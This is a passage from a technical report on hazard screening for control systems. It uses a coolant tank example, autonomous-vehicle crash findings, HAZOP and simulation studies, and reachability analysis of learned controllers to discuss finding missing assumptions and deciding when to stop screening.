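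The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In a passage quoted by Streetsblog (2019), investigators wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. This resembles the instant valve in the tank. The designers had built an assumption about the world into the system, which could not represent a case that violated it.

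The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

The findings above concern the design and the overall quality of the risk assessment, so they don't establish whether Uber's hazard list had an entry for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Engineers could have overlooked the situation, or they could have listed it and relied on the operator to brake. Both would have led to the same design. A better search for hazards would help in the first case, but the second needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on somebody paying attention for hours.

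#### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over to clear the road, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled the software the following month.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible. It becomes an unsafe control action when somebody is under the car, so an STPA table would need that context in the row for "given". Cruise's analysts may have listed it, since misreading the collision could have led the car to the same command anyway. In that case the gap would have been in the loss scenarios.

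### Checking for what is missing

No procedure can find everything that a model leaves out, because that would require a complete description of the world to compare it with. Some checks take little effort, though, and together they would have caught most of the problems with the tank.

#### List the assumptions

Engineers can start from the assumptions they listed beside the constraints when they built the model, and ask what would happen if each assumption were false. The table shows the results for the tank with k = 0.06.

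| Assumption | What happens if it is false | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The valve moves instantly | With a lag of 10 minutes, the level peaks at 2.02 m | Command a new setting and record the flow |
| The reading is current | A delay of more than 8.5 minutes spills coolant on the first fill | Change the level by a known amount and time the reading |
| Supply pressure is steady | If inflow is more than 20% higher at every setting, the resting level is above the rim | Record the pressure for several weeks |
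| The surface is flat | Waves higher than 12.5 cm spill over the rim | Watch the tank while the machine is running |

The last assumption, that the surface is flat, wasn't on the original list because a model with a single number for the level cannot represent any other kind of surface. Such assumptions are the hardest to find. It helps to ask someone who has worked with similar equipment but did not build the model, since the modellers have probably stopped noticing their own assumptions.

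#### Add a lag or a delay to each loop

Every real control loop takes some time to respond, so the engineers should add one lag or delay to each loop and run the screen again. For the tank's valve, they replace the constraint "valve opening falls with level" with three others:

- The commanded opening falls with level.
- The gap is the commanded opening minus the actual opening.
- The actual opening changes at a rate that rises with the gap, and it stops changing when the gap is zero.

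With the valve's lag in the model, the level can overshoot, so overflow returns to the list as undecided. The engineers can then measure the valve or buy a faster one. If overflow had stayed off the list, they would know that ruling it out doesn't depend on the valve's speed, as long as a simple lag describes the valve well enough.

A pure delay is harder to include because the next state depends on both the current level and an earlier one, and QSIM's guarantee does not cover equations with this kind of memory. A cautious option is to return to the model with an unconstrained valve. The engineers can also simulate the delay numerically, and should try values throughout the plausible range from several starting states. For this tank, the worst lag was in the middle of its range, and starting with the valve open made the overshoot much worse.

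#### Vary the environment

The bouncing ball is a reason to repeat this exercise for the surroundings. Each time engineers leave out a small effect, they should note the conditions in which they judged it harmless, and review that decision when the conditions change. For the tank, such a change might be a new machine that draws coolant in bursts, or a move to a building where the pipes get cold.

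HAZOP's guide words can help to generate situations as well as deviations in the plant. The standard guide word "other than" changes "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" into "pedestrians cross other than at crosswalks", which is what happened in Tempe. Picking the right sentence is much easier after an accident. The team has to write down the ordinary expectation before it can apply a guide word to it, and people seldom write down what seems obvious.

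#### Compare the model with recorded data

Recordings of the real plant, or of a similar one, can show that a model is wrong before anyone knows what is missing. The most useful recordings cover periods of change, such as start-ups, tool changes and faults. The model with the instant valve and the model with the slow one fit months of steady running at 1.875 m equally well, so recordings of that period can't show which is right.

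Engineers can make some comparisons without numbers. In the instant-valve model, the level cannot rise through a height and later fall back through it. A single recording of this happening would refute the model, if the engineers can rule out a sensor error and any change in the supply, outlet or controller.

The engineers can also create such a recording safely. If they open an extra drain so that k is 0.10, the tank settles at 1.5 m. When they fill it from empty with the valve initially closed, the instant-valve model predicts that the level will rise smoothly to 1.5 m. With the 10-minute lag, the level instead rises to about 1.56 m, still 44 cm below the rim, before it falls back.

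## Choosing what to simulate and when to stop screening

By this stage the engineers have a list of possible hazards, a set of assumptions and a limited budget for simulations and tests. If they divide the simulations evenly among the hazards, they waste runs on ones they could confirm or rule out with a short calculation or one measurement.

### Sorting the tank's list

An entry is *refuted* if the engineers have proved that no system matching the model can show the hazard. It is *plausible* if they have found values within the stated ranges that produce the hazard, and *undecided* if they have done neither. Refuted entries stay in the record with their conditions, because a different valve or a retrained controller may make the hazard possible.

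Each open entry needs a parameter region, an initial state and a measure of danger before anyone can simulate it. A measure of danger is a number that shows how close a run came to the hazard. For an overflow, the peak level works well. If the simulation records only "overflowed" or "did not overflow", a run that peaks at 1.2 m gets the same result as one that peaks at 1.99 m, and a search program has no basis for choosing which to explore further.

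The table does this for the coolant tank. As before, k is between 0.055 and 0.08 and the controller sets the inflow to exactly 0.30 − 0.10h.

| Hazard | Status | Region to examine | Initial state | Measure of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow while filling, instant valve | Refuted | None | None | None |
| Overflow while filling, slow valve | Plausible | All k, lag unknown | Empty, valve closed or open | Peak level |
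| Overflow while the machine pauses | Plausible | All k, pauses longer than 37 seconds | Level at rest | Time until the level reaches the rim |
| Overflow while filling, slow valve and late reading | Undecided | All k, lag and delay unknown | Empty, valve closed or open | Peak level |
| Tank runs dry, valve stuck shut | Plausible | All k | Level at rest | Time until the level is below 0.1 m |

The slow valve needs less simulation than the table suggests. If the valve starts closed, the overshoot is largest when the lag is 1/k minutes, and the peak level for that worst lag is

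0.30/(0.10 + k) × (1 + e^(−π√(10k)))

This is below 2.0 m whenever k is above about 0.0625, so for 70% of the range no lag can make the tank overflow. If the valve starts open, the tank is safe for every k in the range as long as the lag is below about 3.7 minutes. The engineers should therefore measure the lag before simulating. If it is 3 minutes, that measurement alone refutes the entry for both starting positions.

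The entry with a slow valve *and* a late reading does need simulation. Suppose k is 0.06, the valve starts open and the reading is 3 minutes late. With the slow valve alone, the level peaks at about 1.90 m, and with the late reading alone it doesn't exceed 1.88 m. With both, it reaches about 2.12 m, so the entry is plausible even though each effect looked harmless on its own.

The engineers might respond by adding the float switch described earlier, which shuts the valve at 1.8 m. In this run the level would then stop at about 1.91 m, even with the valve's lag. But if the level sensor is stuck at zero, inflow is still 0.30 when the float switch acts, and the level reaches 2.02 m, so the engineers would have to lower the switch or use a faster valve. Safeguards therefore need to be screened in the same way as hazards, each with its own parameter region and initial states.

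The measures of danger also help set priorities. A pause can overflow the tank in 37 seconds, while a valve that sticks shut takes between 35 and 54 minutes to lower the level to 0.1 m. An operator might deal with the stuck valve but probably not the pause.

### A formal model that feeds a simulator

In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) automated the step from list to simulation for workplaces that people share with robots. In their first scenario, a worker fetches a part, places it in front of a robot, walks back and starts the robot from a control panel. A laser scanner stops the robot when the worker comes near, and an override button disables this protection. The researchers deliberately included two flaws: the robot takes time to stop, and the worker can press the override.

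The first layer of the method describes the worker and the robot as automata, which are diagrams of states and the events that lead from one to another. The software then applies supervisory control theory, whose algorithms normally keep only the behaviours that can still reach a desired state. Huck and colleagues marked collisions as the desired state, so the algorithm kept every behaviour that can end in a collision. A model checker, by contrast, usually gives one example at a time.

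The automata contain the order of events but no durations. For example, the robot can make a safety stop only after the worker has entered the scanner's zone, but the model doesn't specify how soon. The algorithm must therefore include sequences in which the worker reaches the robot before it stops. This makes the list longer, and simulation is needed to determine which sequences are physically possible.

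The simulator receives only the worker's actions. If it replayed the whole sequence, including "robot stops", the robot would always stop on cue and the slow stop would never show up. For each run, the simulator records the highest value of a risk score r:

- r = 0 if the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s
- r = e^(−d) if it moves at least that fast at a distance d from the worker
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it hits the worker with force F, where F_max is the permitted limit

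Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, reports that the first layer kept only 22 of 17,441 feasible sequences in this scenario. That step took at most a second, compared with about half an hour for 500 simulation runs. Huck and colleagues also tested random sampling and Monte Carlo tree search, neither of which used a formal model, with the same budget of 500 runs. Monte Carlo tree search builds sequences step by step and favours choices that have led to high risk scores. On average over ten repetitions, the two-layer method found more unsafe sequences than either.

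The table compares the layers in three scenarios. In the second, a person and a robot assemble a part together, and the third is the same task with a light curtain added. The third row comes from the dissertation, whose counts for the first two scenarios differ slightly from the paper's.

| Scenario | Sequences from the formal model | Confirmed in simulation | Not confirmed | Missed by the formal model |
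|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a part | 22 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint assembly | 83 | 44 | 39 | 11 |
| Joint assembly with light curtain | 83 | 13 | 70 | 0 |

In some of the missed sequences, a worker leaned over the workpiece and pressed the start button with an elbow, causing the robot to hit the worker's head. The formal model did not include this event. Tree search found it because the simulator included the worker's body and the button. The "missed" column counts only sequences that the other two methods found, so the real number of missed sequences may be higher.

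Huck and colleagues call the unconfirmed sequences false alarms, but Huck admits in a footnote to the dissertation that some may be real hazards that the runs did not expose. This report therefore treats them as undecided rather than refuted. With 500 runs and 83 sequences, each sequence gets only about six runs.

How those six runs are chosen matters too. Huck's heuristic starts with combinations of extreme values, such as the fastest and slowest walking speeds, and did slightly better than choosing values at random. It could miss the coolant tank's overflow, which occurs only at intermediate lags when the valve starts closed, so a few runs should use values from the middle of each range.

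Huck and colleagues suggest dividing the simulation budget between the formal model's list and a search that ignores the list. This seems right, because the second search is what found the elbow. They don't recommend a ratio, and it's hard to derive one from their results, which come from simulated workplaces with planted flaws.

### The qualitative pilot

The qualitative pilot proposed at CEA List, a French research institute, was meant to connect the two stages more closely by having a qualitative model supervise a numerical simulation while it runs. In their 2022 poster, Gueuziec and colleagues divided the project into five steps. They had finished unifying the existing theories and were developing a new modelling method. They still had to find a case study, write the program and link the two models.

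By November 2024, Gueuziec had built a prototype that computes a system's possible behaviours and controls a simulation's time step. It takes smaller steps near the borders between regions, as in the earlier Brusselator example, and when a variable changes quickly. It needs both rules because, with either one alone, the simulation crossed borders three times when the real system would not have.

Much of the plan remained unresolved. Gueuziec writes that someone still has to verify the benefit on a more significant case, where each step takes more computation. The user must choose a reference time step and give the program a value for every parameter, so an engineer who does not know the valve's lag cannot run it.

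The pilot as built also does little to find unwanted behaviours, which was one of the project's original aims. The prototype decides how finely to simulate a run, but a person still has to decide which runs are worth doing. Of the two approaches, Huck's is closer to what a safety team needs.

### A HAZOP against a simulation study

A simulation study can also replace the team's screen. Azevedo (2019), in *Modeling and Simulation in Process Hazard Analyses*, tried this on a reactor that turns liquid propene into polypropylene. She listed how each of the plant's devices could malfunction and simulated the consequences with three models of increasing detail. A HAZOP team of four studied the same process in two two-hour sessions, without seeing the simulation results.

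After merging repeated and similar entries, Azevedo had 31 hazard scenarios to compare.

| Result | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Both methods reached similar conclusions | 42% |
| Only the simulation study covered the scenario | 16% |
| Only the HAZOP covered it | 6% |
| Both covered it, and the simulation was more precise | 10% |
| Both covered it, and the HAZOP found further effects | 13% |
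| Both covered it, and the HAZOP overestimated the danger | 13% |

The 16% overstates the benefit of simulation. Many of the extra causes were harmless, such as cooling water at the wrong temperature, which the reactor's controller easily corrected. Azevedo did not simulate another of these causes, a blocked pipe that could send polymer back into a compressor. She found it because her procedure went through every device, and a HAZOP team with a list of devices could have found it too.

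The HAZOP team thought of effects that appear long after a fault and of problems when operators restart the plant. The simulations did not cover restarts, and the models could not represent some pressure losses.

The most useful difference concerned the feed controller. If the valve that purges gas from the recycle line suddenly opens fully, less propene enters the reactor. Polymer builds up, and the suspension of solid particles in liquid can collapse. The HAZOP team underestimated this hazard. In the simulation, the suspension collapsed with the original controller settings, but not after Azevedo divided one of the controller's time constants by ten. A team can hardly be expected to work out the effect of that change through discussion, because it depends on how quickly several flows change.

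The HAZOP took a few hours, while the modelling and simulations took months and relied on models that other researchers had already developed. Azevedo recommends that people assess the scenarios first and simulate only those whose outcome is unclear. In 60% of the cases where the two methods differed significantly, the HAZOP team had been unsure and had asked for a simulation. In the other 40% it had not, so some simulations should cover entries the team feels confident about, especially those that depend on timing.

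The study's evidence is limited because Azevedo judged the HAZOP against her simulations rather than what happened in a plant, and because a smaller second HAZOP team disagreed with the first on some points.

Azevedo also tested whether simulating one fault at a time was enough. Two devices failed within an hour of each other in only about 0.56% of simulated years of operation. But the one-hour limit excludes faults that stay hidden, such as the broken high-level alarm described earlier, so the engineers should still simulate a hidden fault together with a later one.

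### Testing the learned controller

For a learned controller, the simulation should connect the actual trained network to a model of the plant, because a simplified formula may leave out the response that makes a command unsafe. Huck warns that black-box components such as neural networks make a suitable abstraction for the first layer hard to find, in which case searching in simulation alone may work better.

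The screen still provides such a search with its starting states and its measure of danger. For the tank, a search program could vary the starting level, lag and delay to look for the highest peak. In Huck and colleagues' tests, tree search did better than random sampling when unsafe sequences were rare but worse when they were common. It therefore makes sense to begin with a few hundred random runs and switch to a guided search if they reveal few or no hazards.

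If the search finds nothing, the entry is still undecided. Reachability analysis can sometimes refute it. For each time step, the analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, rather than following one run. If none of these sets includes a hazardous state, the system cannot reach one, provided the plant matches the model.

The calculated sets are usually larger than the real ones, for the same reason that Q2's ranges were too wide. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to calculate them. The concrete method keeps a separate range for each variable at each step and discards how the variables are related. The symbolic method expresses every later state in terms of the starting state and the errors added along the way. This preserves the relations and gives tighter sets. The paper's program, CLIPPER, does a quick concrete calculation first and uses the result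 to set up the symbolic one. It also uses branch and bound, which splits a difficult set of starting states into smaller pieces.

Another option is to combine a forward calculation from the starting states with a backward calculation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) takes this approach and finds that it improves performance. It also notes a well-known limit, the curse of dimensionality, which means that the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables.

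One of the benchmarks used for CLIPPER, from a 2025 competition for such tools, is the attitude control of a rotating body, with six variables over 30 time steps. These tools should easily handle the coolant tank with a slow valve, which has two variables, but they cannot handle a car that steers by camera, because each image contains thousands of numbers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools for learned controllers often produced sets that were significantly too large. A result of "cannot exclude overflow" from such a tool is therefore only weak evidence that the tank could overflow.

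### When the simulator repeats the screen's mistake

Engineers often build the simulator from the same drawings and assumptions as the screen. If both assume that a valve responds instantly, 10,000 simulated runs will agree with the screen and none will reveal the real valve's lag. This agreement may make engineers more confident in a wrong conclusion.

In Azevedo's simplest model, for example, a blocked outlet makes the reactor overfill, but its temperature and pressure hardly change, which Azevedo calls a false perception of safety. The most detailed model includes the pressure that builds up when liquid has no room to expand, and in that model the pressure can reach 1.3 times the permitted maximum. An engineer who watched only pressure in the simplest model would have screened out a real hazard.

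At least one check should therefore use evidence that doesn't depend on the shared assumptions, such as a measured valve response or a recording from a similar plant. The assumption checks in the previous section suggest where to look.

When a simulation or recording shows something that is not on the list, the engineers should correct the qualitative model and run the whole screen again. Adding one entry by hand isn't enough. In the robot example, the missing event, "worker presses the button by accident", could occur at many points in the work, and only a new run of the formal model would find all the sequences that contain it.

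Gueuziec describes a program that looks for such surprises. It translates each point of a recorded trajectory into a qualitative state and checks whether the model allows the change from the previous state. For the tank, it could detect the rise and fall that contradict the instant-valve model. The program needs frequent measurements, because a system that crosses two borders between readings appears to make a forbidden jump. If the trajectory comes from a simulation, the contradiction may also come from an error in the simulator.

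### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor or algorithm cannot handle a situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, and must search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set and justify the targets themselves.

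A good screen initially increases the number of known hazardous scenarios. A slow valve combined with a late reading, for example, was just as dangerous before anyone simulated it. A manager who treats the number of open hazards as a measure of failure therefore gives the team a reason to stop looking for more.

Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, but test results give a rough idea of how often new ones still appear. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new kind of hazard is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If six kinds have each occurred once in 400 runs, that chance is about 6/400, or 1.5%. If 400 runs have produced no hazard at all, the chance of one in the next run is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Both figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, so they do not apply to a guided search,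 which picks its runs deliberately. Runs in a simulator that leaves out valve lag also give no information about hazards caused by that lag.

### What other standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety analysis of the AI system, the data used to train and test it, and safety measures once the vehicle is in use. A hazard analysis that mentions only valves and sensors would therefore be too narrow for a learned controller.

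ISO 12100 requires machine designers to identify reasonably foreseeable hazards in every phase of a machine's life, including setting up, cleaning and repair, and to consider foreseeable misuse. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also covers hazards that may arise as a machine's behaviour evolves in the way its designers intended. This clearly applies to a controller that keeps learning after installation. It's less clear how far it applies to a controller whose training has ended, but the maker must still assess the behaviour that the training produced.

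These documents do not require qualitative simulation. They give developers much freedom to choose methods, so developers have to explain why the screen they chose was suitable.

### When to stop, and what a reviewer should find

The engineers can reasonably stop screening when three conditions hold. Every entry on the list has either been refuted under stated conditions or has a planned test or safeguard. A fresh review by someone who did not build the model has added no new hazard. Recent simulations and recordings have shown no behaviour outside the list. Engineers also commonly stop because they run out of time, in which case they should record that reason and name the entries that nobody examined.

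The engineers should start screening again after they retrain the controller, replace a part, move the machine or see an unexpected behaviour in operation. They may not have to repeat all of it. For example, if a new outlet has k = 0.07, the calculation above still shows that a slow valve that starts closed cannot overflow the tank.

A reviewer who was not involved should be able to find the following in the record:

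- the version of the trained controller and of the plant model
- each assumption, with its evidence or a note that there is none
- every entry ever listed, including the refuted ones, with its status and conditions
- for each simulated entry, the parameter region, the initial states, the number of runs and the worst result
- every disagreement between the screen, the simulator and the real plant, and what the engineers changed because of it
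- the reason for stopping, who decided it, and the changes that would reopen the screen

A useful entry would read "overflow while filling, refuted for k from 0.055 to 0.08 and a valve lag below 3.7 minutes, assuming that the level reading is current", not just "Overflow: simulated, passed". The reviewer can then ask for the measured delay in the level reading, and the entry stays open if nobody has measured it.

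The reviewer can also test the record by checking whether the list includes an accident from a similar plant. Another test is to pick an assumption, such as steady supply pressure, and ask the engineers which refutations would fail without it. If they need several days to answer, they probably did not record the assumptions behind each refutation when they crossed the entries off.
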